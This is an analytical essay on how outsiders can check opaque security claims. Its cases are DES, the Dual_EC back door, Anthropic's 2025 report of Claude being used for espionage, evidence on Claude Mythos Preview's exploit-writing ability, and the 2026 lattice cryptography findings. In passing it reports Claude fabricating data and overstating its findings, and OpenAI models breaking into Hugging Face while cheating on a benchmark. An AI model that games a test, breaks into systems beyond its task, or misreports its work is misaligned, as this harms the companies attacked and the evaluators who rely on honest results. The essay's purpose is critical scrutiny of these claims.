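IBM therefore had strong evidence for its design that was too dangerous to publish. Outsiders could not distinguish its silence from that of a designer hiding a trapdoor. The critics had a stronger case when they accused the NSA of shortening the key. According to the Senate summary, the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. In 1998 EFF built a machine that found a DES key in under three days by trying possible keys until one worked.

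The NSA promoted Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the US government, included it in a standard in 2006. Programs use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. NIST published Dual_EC with two fixed values, *P* and *Q*, but did not explain how they were chosen.

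In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, showed why the choice mattered. *P* and *Q* are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working out which number somebody used is extremely hard. The possible back door works as follows:

- At each step, the generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of one coordinate of the point *sQ* and uses *sP* to make its next secret number.
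- Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*.
- That person sees the output, tries the possible values of the few missing bits, and so recovers *sQ*.
- Multiplying by *d* gives *dsQ*, which equals *sP*. This reveals the next secret number, and from there the person can predict all the later output.

Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, but nobody could rule out that someone knew it. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards, and the New York Times linked Dual_EC to that effort. NIST advised against using Dual_EC that month and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. The back door is very likely but unproven, because nobody has published *d*.

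DES and Dual_EC both had unexplained constants and the NSA's support, so outsiders could not use that support to decide which one to trust. A more useful question was what harm an explanation would do. IBM could not justify its S-boxes without revealing a powerful attack. The designers of Dual_EC could have derived *P* and *Q* by a public procedure that ruled out a known *d*, without helping any attacker, so their silence deserved suspicion from the start. However, an outsider in 1977 could not have known that IBM had a good reason for its silence.

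### The 2025 espionage report

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) said the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. The operators had posed as employees of legitimate security firms and split their attacks into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

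Anthropic did not name the victims or publish any *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as the addresses of an attacker's computers or the particular tools it used. Other organisations can search their records for these traces to check whether the same attacker has hit them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasted this with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made much the same point and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. The Stack quoted a consultant who called Anthropic's account "90% Flex 10% Value".

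Other critics doubted how much Claude had done. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that constantly frustrated everyone else. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate cyberattacks*, Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos gave a more modest reading, that the attackers had used existing tools and replaced their usual human operator with an AI agent. This is close to Anthropic's description, since the company wrote that the group had relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

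Indicators would have helped outsiders confirm that the campaign took place and perhaps who was behind it. They would not have confirmed the figure of 80% to 90%, because it depends on Anthropic's records of what people asked Claude to do. Anthropic based the figure on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not explain how it counted a unit of work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person's share of the time was at most about 14%, but the example leaves out the work of choosing targets and building the system that directed Claude.

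Anthropic did include details that weakened its story, admitting that Claude had often overstated its findings and had sometimes made up data, including login details that didn't work. The day after the announcement, Anthropic also corrected the attack's claimed speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error was large, and Anthropic had used the figure to show that no human could have kept up. The company's list of edits includes the correction and an added link to the full report, but no indicators.

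Anthropic may have had reasons for leaving them out. It acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude, so it may have had fewer traces than a firm that investigates victims' computers. Common tools also leave few distinctive traces. Anthropic wrote that it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Some people outside the company could therefore check parts of the account, but the public could not see their conclusions.

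SC Media listed evidence that would strengthen the claims: technical indicators, statements from victims, confirmation by governments and checks by independent researchers. Little evidence has been made public since then. An entry on the campaign in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers and their methods, repeats Anthropic's name for the group and its estimate of about 30 targets, and describes the group only as having a "likely China nexus". The entry adds little unless MITRE had evidence of its own. Later tests of Mythos Preview make it more plausible that an AI model could run most of an intrusion, but they can't show what an earlier model did in September 2025.

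### Comparing the cases

| Case | Claim | What outsiders lacked | Who could check at the time | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A large advance that people could soon misuse | Full model, training code, dataset | A few journalists, research partners, and groups able to build a copy | The advance was real; the misuse came later, mostly with better models |
| DNS flaw, 2008 | A serious flaw that everyone should patch at once | Technical details, for a planned 30 days | Software makers and experts whom Kaminsky briefed | The flaw was real; the details leaked after 13 days |
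| DES, 1977 | A sound cipher with no trapdoor | Reasons for the design | Anyone could test the cipher; cleared senators could see more | The S-boxes resisted a secret attack; the key was too short |
| Dual_EC, 2006 | A secure random number generator | Origin of two constants | Anyone could study the algorithm, but not rule out a back door | A back door is very likely |
| Espionage report, 2025 | A state-linked campaign run mostly by Claude | Indicators, victims' names, activity records | Anthropic; authorities and victims in part | Little public confirmation |

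Readers can't use these cases to estimate how often opaque claims are true. All five are famous, four of them partly because the missing information eventually came out. The list could not include claims that everyone forgot or secrets that nobody has uncovered. Five cases would be too few even if someone had drawn them at random. If all five claims had been true, the overall rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%, since at that rate five randomly drawn claims would all be true about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

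DES and the DNS flaw show that people who withhold their evidence sometimes have very good evidence, and Dual_EC shows that an expert agency's support does not make a claim safe to believe. Outsiders made progress in checking the claims about GPT-2, DES and Dual_EC because they could study the model or algorithm itself or build a copy. They can't recreate a spying campaign from 2025, so they still depend on the people who hold the records.

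## Were the claims about Claude Mythos Preview borne out?

Outsiders have had eight months to check what Anthropic said in April 2026. At first they depended on the few organisations with access and on the bugs that became public. Since June they have also had a public model of the same class. The evidence strongly supports Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, but it is much less clear whether the model finds flaws that other models would miss.

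### Writing exploits

Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but almost all of the 181 relied on the same two bugs. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile reading of the system card, pointed out that Opus 4.6 had found the crashes Mythos Preview started from, and that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed the bugs. Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The post argued that this left it no better than Sonnet 4.6, another earlier Anthropic model.

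The post is right that 181 successes sound like more than they were, but the earlier models had the same two bugs to work with. In the system card passage that the post quotes, Anthropic explains that Sonnet 4.6 also identified both as promising but could not turn them into exploits. Mythos Preview could, and Anthropic was claiming that skill.

A less famous test from April is more informative. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. They graded the worst crash each model could cause from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at levels 1 and 2, a little over twice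 as many as either older model, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also caused ten at level 5, all in fully patched software, while the older models caused none.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* compared those ten results with the "thousands" of serious flaws that Anthropic had announced. The comparison doesn't work because the thousands came from separate, much longer searches. The article also reported that the model had failed to exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux. Carlini and colleagues had reported that failure only for one group of flaws, many of which an attacker could trigger from another machine. They also had nearly a dozen working exploits that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it.

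Two benchmarks published in the following weeks tested the model on many more bugs. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. It keeps V8's own sandbox switched on, and a program does all the scoring. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview reached the top level, running code of its choice, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this in the same setup, though one did it twice with proprietary tooling. ExploitGym, an academic benchmark led by several universities, has 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per flaw and the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. That ratio of about ten to one is a better guide to the gap between the two models than 181 to two.

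Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks itself, although ExploitBench's authors received the transcripts and verified the results. The flaws were also public, so a model might have read about them in training, but that can't easily explain everything. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's authors, wrote that no public source described the technique used in one exploit, which followed a plan that Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

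The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model this capable would have been expected in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a benchmark built by Anthropic, so the index is not fully independent of the company's own test runs. Even so, several different tests now show that Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than earlier models, as Anthropic claimed, though the company's most quoted figure exaggerated the margin.

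### The 198 reports behind "thousands"

When Carlini and colleagues announced thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, professional contractors had reviewed only 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The researchers reasoned that if this rate of agreement held for the remaining reports, they had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of further high-severity ones.

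The 198 reviews were enough for a useful estimate, although Tom's Hardware put their small number in its headline. If Anthropic had drawn the reports at random, the margin of error on the 89% would be about four percentage points either way, however many reports were left unreviewed.

Anthropic sent the contractors the reports with the highest severity rather than a random sample. This matters less than it might, because the claim concerned only high and critical flaws, but it still makes the 89% hard to interpret. The worst flaws may be the easiest to recognise, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. But selecting a rater's highest scores also selects its worst overestimates, which would make the model look less accurate. Readers in April could not tell which effect was larger. If the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, that could also have raised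 the agreement.

April's rate of exact agreement did not hold in the larger check that Anthropic published in May. At that rate, reviewers should have confirmed at least 1,559 of the 1,752 reports as high or critical, but they confirmed 1,094. The software's maintainers were stricter still. In September, the vulnerability researcher Patrick Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may be inclined to play down its faults.

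Yet even by the maintainers' ratings, the model had found thousands of serious flaws. By May it had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers checked some of them and found that about 90.6% were real. If maintainers would accept the high rating for 56% of the real ones (51.3 divided by 91.5), about 3,100 remain. This assumes that the flaws people have rated resemble the rest, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong to fall below a thousand or two. The April figure of "thousands" was a projection based on a rate that turned out too high, but it was about right. The May update counted high and critical flaws together, so it did not show whether more than a thousand were critical.

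flyingpenguin also complained that the system card contains no count of vulnerabilities at all, and concluded that Anthropic's researchers had not put their names to the number. The card does leave it out. But the number appears in the technical post of the same day, which Carlini and the other researchers signed.

Khlaaf's stronger criticism was that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and had not explained how people reviewed the findings. Both complaints were fair in April. In its May update, Anthropic gave a rate for the checked reports, which answered much of the first complaint, and described the review process. Outside firms or Anthropic's staff reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write the report for the maintainer.

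The published rate still overstates the model's accuracy. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. They also come from every Claude model that took part, and reviewers still review the most severe findings first. As a result, nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of the 37,966 suspected flaws would be confirmed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone had sorted them.

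### Why so few patches?

Almost all the flaws were still unpatched in April, and critics expected to judge how much of the announcement was real by the number of published fixes. They counted entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Soon after the launch, VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one that named Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that more than 23,000 findings had led to 126 published entries by July.

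On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers, according to a post on an open-source security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. More than 3,200 of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check, so they may include more false alarms than the rest.

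Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The low number of patches could mean that many reports were worthless, or that maintainers had no time to deal with good ones. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had asked it to slow down, and that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Checks by outside firms also found that most of the reviewed flaws were real, so a shortage of labour more likely explains most of the gap between reports and patches.

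Anthropic's record-keeping gave critics better grounds for suspicion. When Garrity looked in September, the company had updated its public ledger of findings only once since May. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also doubted the company's rate of true positives because the ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That inference is weaker, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that the flaw was already known. In November, however, the company lowered three of its totals after finding that it had counted many flaws more than once.

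The patches prove that Claude found hundreds of real flaws in important software, including OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. They are still far from confirming thousands of flaws individually.

### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Critics most often cited an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, tested small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download, on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had made its main example. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview.

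To get this result, Fort extracted the one function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and which of its data came from the network, and asked each model a single question about it. For the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, he also hinted at the kind of mistake to consider. One model then identified the whole problem, a second identified part of it, and another classified the code as secure.

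Recognising a flaw in a preselected function is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files, so a scanner that wrongly flagged only one in ten would hide the real flaw among some 3,500 false alarms. After a reader raised the problem of false alarms, Fort tested for it by giving each model the repaired version of the FreeBSD function three times. Only one model called it safe every time, and most still reported a flaw that was no longer there. A model that gives the same answer before and after the repair has not shown that it understood the flaw. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would do unaided, and that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable.

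A follow-up experiment was more persuasive. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, then has the model recheck its findings over several rounds. Given the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, five of six models found it in at least two of three runs, and five of the six never flagged the repaired version. AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, which produced hundreds of suspected flaws. The team examined the 30 to 40 that looked most promising and found that several were real and new, including one that appears to be about 26 years old. The computing for all the experiments cost under $100.

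Hindsight may have helped AISLE find the famous flaw, since it knew the type of error when it wrote the scanner's instructions, but hindsight can't explain how it found the new ones. However, Fort did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and acknowledged that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's main product had found in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library.

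Others who tried something similar got mixed results. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran AISLE's scanner with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files, and at first both missed the flaw. On repeated runs over the relevant file, one model found it 17 times out of 17, and the other kept it through the checking stage 11 times out of 14. False alarms were the bigger problem. One run ended with 30 supposed flaws, but a manual check found that only one was real, and it was not the famous one. An extra filtering step cut the 30 to five.

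The security company Semgrep had less success when it gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems, with permission, to find weaknesses). In August, by contrast, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) described a researcher who had replicated such discoveries with commercial models. The researcher credited the software directing the models more than the models themselves.

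These results conflict less than they seem to, because the successful teams built elaborate procedures around their models, while Semgrep mostly just asked the models to find flaws. Mythos Preview needed only a paragraph of instructions and a simple procedure, and it also wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, which none of the small models attempted. AISLE has shown that cheap models used in a well-organised procedure can find some serious flaws, but not that they can do what Mythos Preview did, although people often cited its work as evidence of that.

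### Did the model find more than others would have?

AISLE's results make it harder to attribute the surge in reported vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview's announcement to the model. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries in the CVE list from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch AI later counted about 1,550 entries in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the announcement.

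The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused the rise, but Epoch AI offered another explanation, that companies were searching harder for flaws. Anthropic had given its partners free credits for hunting bugs, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. Companies that search harder will find more flaws even with last year's tools. Separating the two causes would require testing Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget. The best models had also nearly solved every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code.

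Firefox comes closest to such a comparison. In March, before the launch, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 in a single later version while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than twelve times as many, and the second search was harder because the first had already removed some of the bugs. But nobody has published how much computing and staff time went into each search.

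Other Firefox figures suggest that extra effort contributed to the rise in bug fixes. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, more than in the previous 15 months combined, when it averaged at most 28 a month. Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of them. The other 152 were more than five times the old monthly average, so Mozilla was also finding far more bugs by other means.

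Most of the companies that used the model praised it. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with fewer false alarms than its team would expect from human testers. Anthropic also reported that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster. Palo Alto Networks reported doing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it had also used OpenAI's models. These companies had received free credits, and Anthropic published most of the figures. These figures are still better evidence than the April endorsements, which, as flyingpenguin noted, did not mention any specific bug.

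The result for curl was much less impressive. Mythos Preview reported five security vulnerabilities in the program, and the maintainers accepted only one, which was low severity. Epoch AI counted the other four as false positives, while Garrity listed three false positives and one ordinary bug. But other AI tools had already checked the code, and curl does far less than a browser, so the result may only mean there was little left to find.

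AISLE has also matched Anthropic in places. AISLE, which is hardly a neutral party, counted three FreeBSD security advisories for itself and three for Anthropic over roughly the same month. VulnCheck found that AISLE had reported an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. Schneier went further in June, writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. According to the penetration tester's essay, Schneier apparently advises AISLE.

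That flat denial is hard to reconcile with the Firefox results, or with those of XBOW, a security company that had access to the model. XBOW called Mythos Preview a major advance in finding candidate vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code, but thought the much cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. The maintainers' severity ratings give some reason to doubt that its judgement was better. Mythos Preview probably did find more flaws than other models would have for the same money, but nobody has measured how many more, and Anthropic's claim of a "leap" in finding flaws remains unproven.

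### Attacks on whole networks

A real intruder has to do more than exploit one flaw, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an attacker must work through step by step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, which imitates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

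Soon afterwards OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 also completed the company range in three of ten attempts. AISI had tested an early *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview, a copy saved during training, and the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger. Many people mistakenly compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint and concluded that Anthropic was withholding a model no better than one anybody could use. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for the newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both ranges.

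| Model | Company range completed | Industrial range completed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In ten attempts each, two equally good models that succeed about 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time, so the company range results alone can't show that the newer checkpoint was better than GPT-5.5. The results on the industrial range and ExploitBench make a real difference between the two models much more likely.

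Easy tests added to the confusion. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter exercises, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Scores that close to the maximum can't show which model is stronger. The penetration tester's essay adds that most of the benchmarks people cited measured general hacking or work with known bugs, while Anthropic's main claim was about finding and exploiting new ones.

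The checkpoint problem affects Anthropic's own figures too. Anthropic says the models it used to search open-source software for flaws included an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. Some of the flaws it counted may therefore have been found by a version that critics had good reason to compare with GPT-5.5.

Besides lacking defenders, the ranges were easier than a real network because the model started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. Anthropic's system card made the same limited claim, and the tests support it. The model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money might do better. Even so, the launch post's broader warnings about economies and national security went well beyond what AISI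 had tested.

### What the release of Claude Fable 5 added

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, outsiders had mostly seen tests run by the company or its chosen partners. After the release, any customer could set their own tasks, repeat them, and compare the results with those of a rival model at the same cost. Customers could also judge the general programming and reasoning skill that, according to Anthropic, had produced the hacking ability.

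Customers could not test the model that Anthropic had described in April. Fable 5 was a different model, and if it refused to write an exploit or wrote a poor one, a customer could not tell whether it lacked the ability or its safeguards had blocked it, so a success was much more informative than a failure. In October Anthropic began offering vetted security professionals three levels of access with less blocking, including access to its newer model Mythos 5.1. These professionals can run fairer tests than ordinary customers, but Anthropic decides who qualifies.

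Incidents in the months after the release also provided some evidence about practical danger, though most of it does not concern Mythos Preview directly. In late July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI notes that the models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities and acted without human direction. The incident showed that AI models could succeed against a real company's systems, which tests on AISI's ranges could not show. Anthropic then reported that its own models had also got into outside companies' systems during tests, though without exploiting any complex vulnerabilities.

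Attackers do not seem to have rushed to exploit the flaws that AI has found. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that Garrity could trace to AI-assisted discovery. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for vulnerabilities in general. But the figure covers only flaws that became public, usually because someone wanted them fixed. It would miss any flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret.

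Anthropic's case for withholding the model was that defenders would benefit from a head start before rivals caught up, which Graham forecast would take six to 18 months. If anything, rivals caught up sooner, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in less than four months. Mozilla and other companies with their own security staff used the time to fix hundreds of flaws. But volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that those companies rely on, and seven months after the announcement Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. The delay gave some defenders an advantage, but there is no way to tell how many attacks it prevented.

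## What could outsiders learn from the 2026 cryptography warnings?

Outsiders could check many of the claims about Mythos Preview once patches appeared and a similar model went on sale. They have had much less to examine in cryptography, where two separate sets of findings were announced within a week and many people confused them. The first is Anthropic's four papers on *lattice cryptography*, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic showed a draft to cryptographers in mid-November and published the papers on 30 November, so anyone can now study them. The second is a set of undisclosed weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement of 5 December that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

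The confusion mattered because the two sets of findings have opposite implications for the migration to new schemes. The undisclosed weaknesses lower confidence in the schemes being replaced, which makes the migration more urgent. Someone who confused them with the lattice papers, which slightly lower confidence in the replacements, might have decided to pause the migration instead.

### From a workshop to a rumour about RSA

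On 15 November, the night before a two-day cryptography workshop at MIT, an Anthropic employee who had declined an invitation posted a 283-page paper in the group's Slack channel. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* reports that Aayush Jain of Carnegie Mellon University, an attendee, recalled the message as a casual apology for not coming. The sender asked the group to share the paper only with close collaborators. The roughly 20 cryptographers spent the night analysing it. Its title began with "galactic", which specialists use for an algorithm that beats its rivals only on problems too large to arise in practice, but people who heard about the paper second-hand missed that clue.

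Much of the public alarm began on the blog of Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) gives the dates. In a comment on 24 November, Aaronson mentioned many rumours that one or both companies had a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. The next day he posted that he was "virtually certain" the companies had results that would break some current cryptography, but much less sure what those results were. After the comment about factoring spread on X, Aaronson added that what he was nearly certain of fell far short of fast factoring.

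Two days later, Aaronson (2026) clarified in *Every call* that he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not put any system in use in imminent danger. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous results, which he took seriously but could not substantiate. His prediction about the theoretical breakthrough came true within three days.

By then the cryptographers from the workshop were preparing a public response. Many of them had joined the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members assess reported breaks and advise on how to disclose them. The members, who include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The group put up its website before its statement was ready, so visitors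 found a list of eminent members and a promise of a statement to come. At about 3:30 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 29 November, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to the site on X, and the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday.

Later that day, Weis explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that the post was not an announcement. Meanwhile, Elon Musk replied to a post about rumours that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048, the version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys that much of the internet uses. He wrote that he had "heard this from a few people". Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

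Outsiders could not tell how many separate sources all this talk came from. Hearing a rumour from five people tells you little more than hearing it from one if all five got it from the same place. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University, a member of the review group, told CNN that the episode was "a horrible game of telephone" and that Anthropic's publication date had kept shifting.

Anthropic published the papers on the evening of 30 November, hours after outsiders guessed the main paper's title from a fingerprint posted on X. The review group released its assessment soon after.

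### Faster in theory, useless at real key sizes

A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Many lattice-based cryptographic schemes rely on the difficulty of *learning with errors*, the task of finding the secret numbers in a set of linear equations when each equation is off by a small unknown amount. School algebra can solve the equations if they are exact, but nobody knows a practical way to solve a large set with these errors.

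In an *unstructured* scheme, all the coefficients in the equations are random, which makes the keys large. A *structured* scheme arranges them in blocks that follow a pattern, so one row determines the rest of its block and the keys can be much smaller. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use structured lattices.

Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the blocks get larger. Such an algorithm can still be useless. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and the new one takes 2^(30 × (log₂ *n*)²).

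| Size of problem (*n*) | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,920 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^4,320 |
| 16,384 | 2^16,384 | 2^5,880 |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one at a size of about 4,400. Its advantage keeps growing beyond that, but no computer could ever carry out 2^4,400 steps, so neither attack is feasible at those sizes. When mathematicians call an algorithm *asymptotically* faster, they mean only that it is faster once the problem is large enough.

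The new attack is even less useful against the real standards than in this example. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the speed-up appears as the size of each block grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more blocks. The number of blocks appears in the exponent of the new algorithm's running time, so adding blocks makes the attack much slower.

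The review group used AI models to improve the attack, then estimated that it would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations (about 10^301) against the smallest versions of the two standards. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 10^116. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave 2^1,000 as the minimum number of *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer. Needing that many qubits would also rule out a practical attack, but the review group was counting operations, which measure the amount of work rather than the size of the machine.

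### What the review group could and could not check

The review group concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far from practical. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older schemes with far fewer resources. It also recommended *hybrids*, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them.

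Some members had a stake in the answer, such as Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both standards. But the papers are public, so specialists without one can challenge the assessment. Cloudflare researchers published their own analysis on 1 December and also found that the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

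CIRG had less information for judging Anthropic's negative results. Anthropic told the group that the models had found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG called this meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure. But unlike a successful attack, which comes with an algorithm others can check, a failed search proves little unless others know how thorough it was. The group therefore asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

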